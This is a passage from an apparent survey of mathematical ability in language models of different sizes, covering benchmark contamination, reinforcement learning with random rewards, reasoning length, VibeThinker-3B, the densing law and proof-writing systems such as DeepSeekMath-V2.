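In Qwen2.5, whose chat models write only a few hundred tokens, accuracy rose with every increase in size, from 21.3% at 0.5B to 61.4% at 7B, 72.9% at 32B and 74.9% at 72B. The Qwen3 result is therefore weak evidence that larger models are worse at arithmetic, but in both families the largest sizes add little accuracy.

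The token limit matters far more than the 14B model's lead for judging the effect of model size. Going from 0.6B to 32B added 34 points without a limit but 3 with a limit of 1,024 tokens, because models of every size often reached the limit before answering.

Maths specialisation helped only at the smaller of the two sizes tested. At 1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math scored 51.4% and the general model 43.0%, but at 7B they scored 60.7% and 61.4%. Reasoning training also had mixed effects. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% using an average of 379 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% using 6,066. But the reasoning version of the 3.8B Phi-4-mini scored 16 points higher than the ordinary one.

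### Everyday maths below 4B

The developer matters even more among very small models than among larger ones. *EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025) tested 23 models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters on new questions in 13 everyday categories, from simple sums to successive discounts on a shirt.

| Model | Parameters | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.014B | 1.9 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 16.8 |
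| SmolLM2 | 0.135B | 28.8 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.36B | 48.8 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 93.1 |
| AceMath (maths) | 1.5B | 95.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 91.4 |

A hundredfold increase in size added 15 points in Pythia, an older family of base models, while a thirteenfold increase added 52 points in the newer SmolLM2. Qwen2.5-0.5B beat both SmolLM2-1.7B and Pythia-1.4B, which fits Karki and colleagues' view that design and training start to matter more than size from about 1B parameters upwards.

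AceMath, the only maths-specialised model in the table, scores 2.6 points higher than the general Qwen2.5-1.5B. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 650 questions, which would make this lead about two standard errors, so it is probably real but small. The scoring may favour models that write long responses, because a response is marked correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. The researchers estimate that about 4% of wrong responses contain the right answer by accident.

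### Reciting MATH-500

New questions avoid contamination, but they don't show how much it affected older scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by giving models only the first part of a question. A model that has never seen the question can't reliably guess the rest, so an exact completion is strong evidence that the text was in its training data.

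Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the general Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some completions are hard to explain unless the model had seen the question in training. For example, one opening asked how many integers greater than 1 meet a condition, but was cut off before stating the condition. Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing condition, which involved $2^{24}$, and then gave the right answer.

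The specialised model also correctly answered 53.6% of these cut-off questions, compared with 72.2% of the complete ones. On two sets that appeared after Qwen2.5's release, the 2025 AIME and the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, neither Qwen model completed any question from its first 60%.

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reported that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. The same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues wanted to explain these results.

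Layout is part of the explanation. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.6% when the question comes in Qwen's standard chat layout and 72.2% without it. Much of the apparent gain from training therefore only recovers accuracy the model already had without that layout.

They attribute the rest to memorisation combined with a side effect of clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on changes in a token's probability. Under random rewards, clipping on average pushes a token's probability back down once it has risen by more than 20%. A token that starts at 85% would have to pass 102% to be pushed down, which is impossible, so its probability drifts upwards. Memorised answers consist of such high-probability tokens.

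For a comparison without leaked questions, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps and trained the model on the 5-step and 10-step ones. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance, which eventually exceeded the best of 16 answers from the model before this training. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

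Rulin Shao's group had offered a different explanation, that the training brings out useful habits Qwen already has, such as working through a problem in program code. Wu and colleagues reply that the model's answers before and after training overlap much more on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic, as expected if the model is recalling answers. This does not settle the matter, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition problems in many ways besides being new. New competition problems of similar difficulty would have been a better control. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how such training activates memorised shortcuts. The evidence that Qwen2.5 saw MATH-500 is strong, whichever explanation of the random-reward results is right.

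### Which comparisons this weakens

The next table shows the base models' recitation results alongside the tuned models' accuracy, with the standard chat layout and 16 answers per question. Minerva Math is the set of 272 undergraduate problems from 2022.

| Test | Recited by Qwen2.5-Math 7B base (%) | Recited by Qwen2.5 7B base (%) | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, tuned (%) | Qwen2.5 7B, tuned (%) | Llama-3.1 8B, tuned (%) |
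|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 82.0 | 73.7 | 38.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 27.1 | 25.0 | 14.4 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 3.0 |

Leaked tests most weaken the comparison between specialised and general Qwen2.5 models. The specialised model leads by 8 points on MATH-500, the test its base model reproduces best from memory. Its lead on the other four tests ranges from zero to 5 points, and each of those gaps could be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the MATH-500 lead came from memorisation, because low scores on the hard tests leave little room for a lead. In the previous generation, Qwen2-Math-7B kept a 7-point lead over the general model on the Hong Kong homework problems, even when a problem counted as solved only if the model solved every randomised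 version.

Comparisons between Qwen and Llama on MATH are also doubtful, including Qwen2.5-Math 7B's lead over Llama-3.1-405B. The 405B model was far ahead on Minerva Math, which Qwen can barely reproduce from memory. But contamination does not explain all of Qwen's strength, because both tuned Qwen models beat the 8B Llama on all five tests, including the two new ones.

Leaked tests affect size comparisons within a family because larger models memorise more. Given 60% of a MATH-500 question, the Qwen3 base models reproduced the rest exactly in 21.8% of cases at 4B, 32.0% at 8B and 43.6% at 14B. Some of the improvement with size on this test could therefore come from better recall. Tuning hides memorisation without necessarily removing it. The tuned Qwen3-8B reproduced the rest in only 5.8% of cases, so a low figure for a tuned model doesn't show that its training data was clean.

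ContextMATH helps to put an upper limit on the effect of memorisation. It rewrites the MATH-500 problems as stories, which disrupts word-for-word recall. Qwen3-14B solved 81.9% of the rewritten problems, down from 92.6% of the originals. Memory of the exact wording probably accounts for less than that 11-point drop, since the stories are also harder to read. The AIME results also suggest that the effect is limited. Qwen3's base models could reproduce part of the 2024 paper and none of the 2025 one, but hiding conditions in the problems lowered the tuned 32B model's score by about the same amount in both years, 24 points for 2024 and 25 for 2025.

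### What maths tuning does to other abilities

A model that improves at maths may get worse at other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, all strong at maths. The tests covered other reasoning tasks, such as coding, science questions and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. The paper used a "Transferability Index" to measure how far gains in maths carried over to these tasks. Some models improved on them and others did not.

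In a controlled comparison that trained Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, reinforcement learning generally preserved or improved the model's other abilities, while supervised tuning on worked solutions often damaged them. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces, whereas supervised tuning trains it to imitate text that another model wrote.

The physics results from the Hong Kong group are consistent with this. OpenMath2-Llama-3.1, which NVIDIA tuned on worked maths solutions, did worse in physics than the general Llama models. Qwen2.5-Math, whose training ended with reinforcement learning, showed no such drop, but it also had far more maths pre-training, so the tuning method may not be the reason.

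## Long reasoning and very small models, 2025 to 2026

The best small models for mathematics in 2024 were specialised for the subject and wrote short solutions, but they still failed most contest problems. Small models trained to reason at length can now make up for part of their lack of size by writing thousands of extra tokens. In June 2026 a 3B model scored 94.3% on that year's AIME, level with open-weight models more than 200 times larger. On harder tests, however, larger models in the same family usually still score much higher.

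### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with six much smaller reasoning models. DeepSeek made the smaller models by tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, and used no reinforcement learning. The 2024 scores below come from the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, and the 2025 scores from *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which omits the 7B model.

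| Parameters | Starting model | AIME 2024, single answer (%) | AIME 2024, vote of 64 (%) | AIME 2025, single answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 | 52.7 | 22.8 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 | 83.3 | – |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 | 80.0 | 44.5 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 49.6 |
| 8B | Llama-3.1 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 27.8 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 56.3 |

Among the four Qwen-based models, single-answer accuracy on the 2024 contest rises by 27 points from 1.5B to 7B, 14 from 7B to 14B, and only 3 from 14B to 32B. With a majority vote, accuracy levels off at 7B, and the 7B model gets as many questions right as the 32B. The two smallest models started from maths-specialised models, which probably raises their scores above what their size alone would give.

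Size made more difference on the newer contest. The 70B Llama model's lead over the 8B grew from 20 points on the 2024 contest to 29 on the 2025 contest, because the 8B's score fell much further.

Training small models to reason at length was much harder without a teacher model. When DeepSeek-AI applied reinforcement learning directly to the general Qwen2.5-32B for over 10,000 steps, it reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled 32B model. Earlier attempts with a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model had failed. As the models' answers grew longer, they became repetitive but not more accurate.

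A 7B maths specialist, Qwen2-Math-7B, did better. After about 10,000 training updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own tuned version. Maths pre-training may have helped it produce enough correct attempts to learn from, but DeepSeek-AI did not run a controlled comparison of the general and specialised 7B models.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Qwen3 is better for measuring the effect of size because it comes in eight sizes, each of which can answer with or without long reasoning. The Qwen Team allowed up to 38,912 tokens for each AIME answer.

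| Model | AIME 2024, thinking on (%) | AIME 2024, thinking off (%) | AIME 2025, thinking on (%) | AIME 2025, thinking off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10.7 | 3.4 | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.7B | 48.3 | 13.4 | 36.8 | 9.8 |
| 4B | 73.8 | 25.0 | 65.6 | 19.1 |
| 8B | 76.0 | 29.1 | 67.3 | 20.9 |
| 14B | 79.3 | 31.7 | 70.4 | 23.3 |
| 32B | 81.4 | 31.0 | 72.9 | 20.2 |
| 30B-A3B | 80.4 | 32.8 | 70.9 | 21.6 |
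| 235B-A22B | 85.7 | 40.1 | 81.5 | 24.7 |

With thinking on, the 2025 score rises by 50 points from 0.6B to 4B and by 7 from 4B to 32B. That is about 61 points per tenfold increase in size in the first range and 8 in the second. With thinking off, the score also levels off at about 4B, but near 20% rather than 70%. Long reasoning therefore raised the plateau in this family but did not much change the model size at which it begins.

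The 235B model scores 8.6 points higher than the 32B on the 2025 contest and 4.3 points higher on the 2024 one. These gaps equal about two and a half questions and one question respectively, so they are weak evidence that accuracy starts rising again at the largest size.

Thinking helped the smallest models least. On the 2025 contest, it added 12 points at 0.6B and 27 at 1.7B, but between 46 and 57 at every size from 4B upwards. A model probably has to get most individual steps right, and detect some of its mistakes, before longer reasoning helps much. From 4B upwards, thinking mattered far more than size. The 4B model with thinking on scored 41 points higher than the 235B model with it off.

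The plateau is partly due to distillation from the 32B and 235B models. After the first round of distillation, an 8B model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6%, while adding a second round of distillation instead raised it to 74.4%. Without larger teachers, the small Qwen3 models would probably have scored lower and the curve would have been steeper.

### How specialist methods moved into general models

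Qwen3 is a general-purpose model family, but its training included most of what had distinguished specialist maths models in 2024. The Qwen Team used Qwen2.5-Math, together with its general and coding models, to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and other training text. A second stage of pre-training added about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with a larger share of science, code and reasoning.

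Tuning of the two largest models also began with specialist skills. The first stage after pre-training taught long reasoning, and the second applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning raised the 235B model's score on the 2024 AIME from 70.1% to 85.1% in only 170 steps. Two more stages trained the models to give short answers and to handle general tasks such as following instructions and using tools.

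The general stages slightly reduced accuracy in maths. The 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8% to 81.4%, a drop equivalent to less than one question, while its score on LiveBench, a broad test, rose from 68.6% to 74.9%. The Qwen Team suggested that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised abilities, and accepted this to make the model more versatile.

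### Computation per answer

A small model that writes a long answer can cost as much to run as a large model that writes a short one. Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. The computation for an answer is therefore approximately

$$C \approx 2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times T$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ is the number of tokens written. A 3B model that writes 40,000 tokens and a dense 72B model that writes 1,670 tokens need about the same amount:

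$$2 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times 40{,}000 = 2.4 \times 10^{14}$$

$$2 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times 1{,}670 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{14}$$

The 72B model has 24 times as many parameters, so the 3B model can write 24 times as many tokens for the same computation.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This makes little difference for short answers but a great deal for long ones. Consider a 3B model with 36 layers, each 2,048 numbers wide, which is the shape of the 3B model described below. Over a 40,000-token answer, each new token has on average 20,000 earlier ones, so attention adds about

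$$4 \times 36 \times 2{,}048 \times 20{,}000 \approx 5.9 \times 10^{9}$$

operations per token. The formula counts $6 \times 10^{9}$, so the true cost is about double. The small model still needs far less memory. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 6 gigabytes and those of the 72B model 144.

Extra tokens also improve accuracy more in one long solution than in many short ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of 366 competition problems from 2024 with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking a vote of 16 GPT-4o answers used more tokens than R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score. A model can correct an earlier mistake within a long solution, but not across separate short answers, because they can't build on each other.

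Voting works better with reasoning models, but it takes a lot of computation. The distilled 7B model needed 64 answers per problem to reach 83.3% on the 2024 AIME. If the answers are equally long, that takes as much computation as 14 answers from the 32B model, which scores 72.6% with a single answer.

### VibeThinker-3B

The most striking result for a small model came from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model specialised in program code, and trained it in four stages. (This is a different team from the one behind UGMathBench.)

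1. **Supervised tuning.** Stronger models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team filtered out wrong ones. The first round of tuning used all the remaining data. The second used only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens, to problems that an earlier 1.5B model had failed in at least six of eight attempts. The team saved the model repeatedly during training, picked the versions that found the most varied correct solutions in each subject, and merged their weights.
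2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised mathematics, then code, then science, with room for 64,000 tokens.
3. **Self-distillation.** The team collected correct solutions from the versions saved after each subject and used them to train a single model. It favoured solutions that this model still considered unlikely, because those had more to teach it.
4. **Instruction training.** A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following requests about format, length and content.

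The second stage uses a variant of GRPO that gives more weight to questions of intermediate difficulty. If $p(q)$ is the share of attempts at question $q$ that succeed, the weight is

$$w(q) = \exp\big(-\gamma\, D(p(q) \,\|\, 0.5)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the distance of $p(q)$ from one half and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A question that the model gets right half the time has the full weight of 1.

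Once the model was accurate at mathematics, the team also rewarded shorter correct answers. Normally every correct answer earns 1. In this phase, three correct answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens would earn 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. The average reward for correct answers stays at 1 and wrong answers still earn nothing, so a short wrong answer always earns less than a long correct one.

The table compares the result with those of larger models. HMMT is a student contest, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 olympiad-level problems with short answers, and GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

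| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker | 3B | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| VibeThinker, with claim checking | 3B | 97.1 | 95.4 | 80.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397B | 91.3 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 90.2 | 76.7 | 61.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 120B | 93.2 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
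| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 93.3 | 95.4 | 81.8 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | unpublished | 91.7 | 97.5 | 83.1 | 91.9 |

With single answers, VibeThinker matches DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three maths tests within sampling error. It trails GLM-5 by 9 points on HMMT and 6 on IMO-AnswerBench.

Claim checking raises the model's scores but requires much more computation. The model writes 32 solutions, picks out five key claims from each, and tries to confirm or refute them. Each solution's vote is weighted by the share of its claims that pass, raised to the fifth power. A solution counts as 1 if all five claims pass and 0.33 if four do, so two solutions with no rejected claims outvote five with one rejected claim each.

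Writing 32 solutions with a 3B model takes as much computation as writing one equally long solution with a model that has 96B active parameters, and checking the solutions takes more. DeepSeek-R1 has 37B active parameters. The 97.1% therefore shows what the small model can achieve with a lot of computation.

The team's previous model, VibeThinker-1.5B, also started from a maths specialist, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME, according to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025). The 3B model scores 91.4% on the same contest, but it also had a different starting model, better training data and more lenient marking, so the 17-point gain does not measure the effect of doubling the size.

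Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the result. The base model dates from 2024, before all the contests in the table, although later training data could have included reworded versions of their problems. VibeThinker-3B also passed 123 of 128 attempts at 32 problems from programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026, just before its release. Gemini 3 Flash passed about as many.

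There are other reasons to read the comparison cautiously. Hochlehnert and colleagues had earlier retested models that various groups built from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, and found that most of the gains from further reinforcement learning were not significant. One group had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points that disappeared on retesting, and only one model, DeepScaleR, improved reliably across tests. VibeThinker's lead over other models of its size is much larger than the gains they disputed. But Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, points out that the scores for the other models come from many reports, without a shared test setup. Xu and colleagues also did not remove each training stage in turn, so it is unclear which ones mattered most.

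### Why AIME no longer separates strong models

Most of VibeThinker's publicity is based on its AIME score, but AIME can no longer distinguish between strong models. Nine larger models that Xu and colleagues class as top-tier have 2026 scores, all between 89.8% and 95.8%, a difference of less than two of the 30 questions. For a model that gets 28 right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 79% to 98%, which includes all nine scores. By September 2026, two closed models had full marks.

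The same ceiling hides differences between model sizes. Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February 2026, gains 7 points on the AIME from 4B to 397B but 32 points on IMO-AnswerBench. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS gains 3 points on the AIME from 20B to 120B and 14 on IMO-AnswerBench. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems, so the gaps on it are about ten and four times their standard errors. An AIME curve that flattens at 4B shows only that a 4B model can solve most AIME problems, since larger models in these families can still solve many harder problems that the smaller ones can't.

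VibeThinker leads Qwen3.5-4B by 10 points on the AIME and by 28 on IMO-AnswerBench, which is harder. Its high AIME score is therefore probably not due only to the contest having become easy.

Combining contests makes rankings slightly more accurate. When Hariri and colleagues pooled four contests, single-answer rankings put about 7% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with roughly 10% on most single contests. However, adding questions doesn't help if strong models answer nearly all of them correctly.

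### Does reasoning need fewer parameters than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain their result with the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They propose that solving a problem with a checkable answer relies on a limited set of reusable skills, such as searching for an approach, keeping to the problem's conditions and correcting errors, which might fit into a few billion parameters. Broad knowledge consists of a very large number of separate facts, each of which takes up space. If this is right, small models can catch up with larger ones in mathematics but not in general knowledge.

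There is good evidence that a model's factual knowledge depends on its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) presents 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year in which an obscure institution was founded. Storing one year out of about 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits, however well the model reasons. Earlier experiments suggest that models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 3B model could store roughly 6 to 12 billion bits.

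Across 93 open-weight models of 0.135B to 1,600B parameters, accuracy on these questions rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which explained 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active ones. Li probably overstates the fit somewhat, because he dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. That favours questions on which accuracy follows size.

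The hypothesis also fits the undergraduate results from 2025. For Qwen models, size helped more than maths training in statistics and physics, but not in calculus, which depends less on facts and conventions.

Xu and colleagues take VibeThinker's lower score on GPQA-Diamond as a sign that a small model lacks knowledge, but its narrow training or older base model may be partly responsible, since Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger and scores 6 points higher. The hypothesis also suggests that model size should matter more on GPQA-Diamond, which supposedly measures knowledge, than on IMO-AnswerBench, which supposedly measures compressible reasoning. Yet from the smaller to the larger model, Qwen3.5 gains 12 points on GPQA-Diamond and 32 on IMO-AnswerBench, and GPT-OSS gains 9 and 14.

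A defender of the hypothesis could reply that it is about what a small model can achieve with the best training, not what most small models achieve. VibeThinker's lead over Qwen3.5-4B on IMO-AnswerBench supports this reply, because it shows that the 4B model's low score is not the limit for its size. GPQA-Diamond is also a poor test of pure knowledge, because its questions require reasoning too.

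It is unclear whether small models can acquire such skills on their own. VibeThinker learned from solutions that stronger models wrote, and DeepSeek's early attempts to train small models without a teacher model failed. A few billion parameters may be enough to hold the skills even if discovering them takes a much larger model.

It is also unclear how far VibeThinker's skills extend. Raschka notes that its documentation recommends it for checkable problems in mathematics, code and science. The documentation also states that its training did not cover tool use or agentic programming. The maths tests all have short final answers, like the problems used in its training. When researchers rewrote AIME problems as stories, smaller Qwen3 models lost a larger share of their accuracy than bigger ones did, and VibeThinker might too.

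Another small reasoning model, EngGPT2, had similarly uneven results in a university study. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models on the same tests. EngGPT2, which has 16B parameters, 3B of them active, beat Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. It did worse than both on Italian language and culture, calling software functions and long documents. Llama and Gemma are not reasoning models, so the AIME result mainly shows the benefit of reasoning training. Calling functions and handling long documents have little to do with factual knowledge, which suggests that a small model's weaknesses also depend on which skills its developer chose to train.

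Results from a wide range of models therefore suggest that knowledge needs many parameters, but the evidence that advanced mathematical reasoning is possible without them comes mostly from a few unusually well-trained small models.

### Inkling and Inkling-Small

A comparison from July 2026 shows the same division between reasoning and knowledge within one model family. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 276B parameters, 12B of them active. The company's earlier model, Inkling, has 975B parameters, 41B of them active. Inkling-Small needs about 29% as much computation for an answer of the same length.

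Inkling-Small scored 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, while Inkling scored 29.7%. The small model was ahead at every level of thinking effort. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling still had broader knowledge and better factual accuracy. Inkling also scored higher on a set of banking tasks, with 23.7% against 15.5%.

These results do not isolate the effect of size, because Thinking Machines Lab began training Inkling-Small later than the larger Inkling, with a better mix of data and an improved method, and used Inkling as one of its teachers. Humanity's Last Exam also covers subjects other than maths, so the comparison is weaker evidence about mathematical accuracy than the Qwen3.5 results.

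### The densing law

The repeated success of newer small models raises the question of how fast the size needed for a given score is shrinking. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposed a measure called capacity density, defined as

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{size of the reference model with equal performance}}{\text{actual size}}$$

A 3B model that performs as well as a 6B reference model has a density of 2. Among open-weight base models, the maximum density doubled about every three months on some widely used tests. Li cites a later estimate of 3.5 months. At that rate, the size needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of

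$$2^{12/3.5} \approx 11$$

in a year. The law describes a trend in how developers build models, so nothing guarantees that it will continue. The researchers expected it to hold for a considerable time. According to Tsinghua University, the same team develops MiniCPM, a series of small models for personal devices.

The Qwen families suggest a slower rate for base models. The Qwen Team judged the 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B Qwen3 base models comparable to the 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 base models, respectively. On MATH, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 62.1%. The required size therefore roughly halved in the seven months between the releases, whereas the law predicts a fourfold reduction.

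Among tuned reasoning models, the change has sometimes been far faster. About three months after the original 235B model came out, the updated Qwen3-4B almost matched it on the 2025 AIME at nearly one-sixtieth of the size. The law predicts less than a twofold reduction over that period. The rate varies so much between tests and stages of training that a single doubling time is a poor guide to how small a good maths model will be in a year.

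Li found no such trend for factual knowledge. The law predicts that models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 points a month on his questions. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, the gain was 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). He concluded that the law holds for skills such as reasoning but not for facts.

A critique titled *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show* accepts most of the link between size and factual recall but objects to this conclusion. It calls the original densing law paper "very suspect", but argues that Li's results do not directly falsify the law, which concerns performance on other tests. On this reading, Li has shown only that newer open-weight models of the same size do no better on his own set of facts.

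## Proofs and research problems: open-weight, specialised and closed systems to December 2026

Proof contests can distinguish between strong models better than the AIME can, and unpublished research problems can do so better still. Open-weight models have reached gold-medal standard in proof contests, but the best closed models were still far ahead on research problems in October 2026.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

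On November 27, 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model specialised in writing proofs. The download is 689 gigabytes (Willison, 2025), and DeepSeek lists the model at 685B parameters, almost 100 times as many as the 7B DeepSeekMath of 2024. DeepSeekMath had shown that a small specialist could beat a much larger general model, but the results of DeepSeekMath-V2 can't support the same argument because it is one of the larger open-weight models.

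Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, set out to fix a weakness of training on final answers. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning and still earn the full reward, and many proof problems have no number to check. Models trained this way also tended to accept proofs with obvious flaws. The new training had three parts:

- **A verifier.** This model reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it has a fatal error. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs for them and had mathematicians score a sample. The closer the verifier's score was to the mathematician's, the more reward it earned.
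- **A check on the verifier.** A verifier rewarded only for its scores could give a bad proof the right score and invent the faults. A second model therefore rated whether the faults were real and justified the score, and this rating multiplied the verifier's reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate.
- **A proof writer.** This model writes a proof and then assesses it by the verifier's rules.

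Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the writer's score for its own proof, and $m$ the rating of that self-assessment. A correctly formatted answer earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the writer scores it 0 and explains the faults properly, but nothing if the writer scores it 1. The writer therefore earns the most by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

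As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof, confirmed any faults with the second check, and used the results to train the verifier further. In the last two rounds this process replaced human marking entirely.

For the hardest problems, the finished model began by writing 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses checking each proof. In each later round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of its analyses, and wrote a new proof from every pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A full 16 rounds could produce about 8,000 proofs of one statement.

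With this search, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which is gold-medal standard. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek's own experts graded the proofs. The problems had been public for months before the release, so some could have been in the training data.

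A later test avoids both problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) submitted AI solutions to the official graders of the December 2025 Putnam. A different DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, used the DeepSeekMath-V2 procedure and scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants. The graders knew that an AI system had written the solutions.

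A much smaller model soon reached Olympiad gold. BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* reports that SU-01, with 30B total parameters and 3B active, scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, the same as DeepSeekMath-V2. It also scored 35 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where the gold threshold was 25. SU-01 drafts, checks and revises each proof, typically producing around 100,000 tokens. As with VibeThinker-3B, long reasoning seems to have made up for having few parameters.

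### RedNote's perfect Olympiad score

In July 2026 dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, became the first AI model to get full marks at the IMO, scoring 42 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Chen also reported that RedNote had promised to publish the weights. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 the year before.

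RedNote's AI lab, dots studio, released dots3-note Preview on August 14. It is a general model that anyone can download, and it accepts text, images, video and audio. The lab's model card, *dots3-note-prev*, gives the model's size as 280B parameters, 16B of them active, and describes it as the lightest member of its family.

However, RedNote achieved the perfect score with a separate branch of the model (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). It ran the branch inside an internal system that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. RedNote included neither the branch nor the system in the August release, and it is unclear whether the branch had extra training in mathematics.

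The result still suggests that a specialist model is not necessary at this level, because the branch came from a general model. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* likewise attributes the company's 2025 gold to a general-purpose reasoning model. RedNote's score is weaker evidence about model size. If the branch was the same size as the released model, 16B active parameters were enough for a perfect score, but it also used outside tools and an unknown amount of computation.

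### First Proof's third batch

Olympiad problems are designed for students to solve in a few hours. First Proof, a non-profit foundation run by mathematicians, uses problems that arose in research. The contributors had solved the problems but not published the solutions, so no model could have had access to the answers.

In October 2026 First Proof (2026) gave ten such problems to five systems, which each had 24 hours and no human help. The known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Thirty experts reviewed the anonymised answers, with two or three referees for each. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score less than no answer, and that an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

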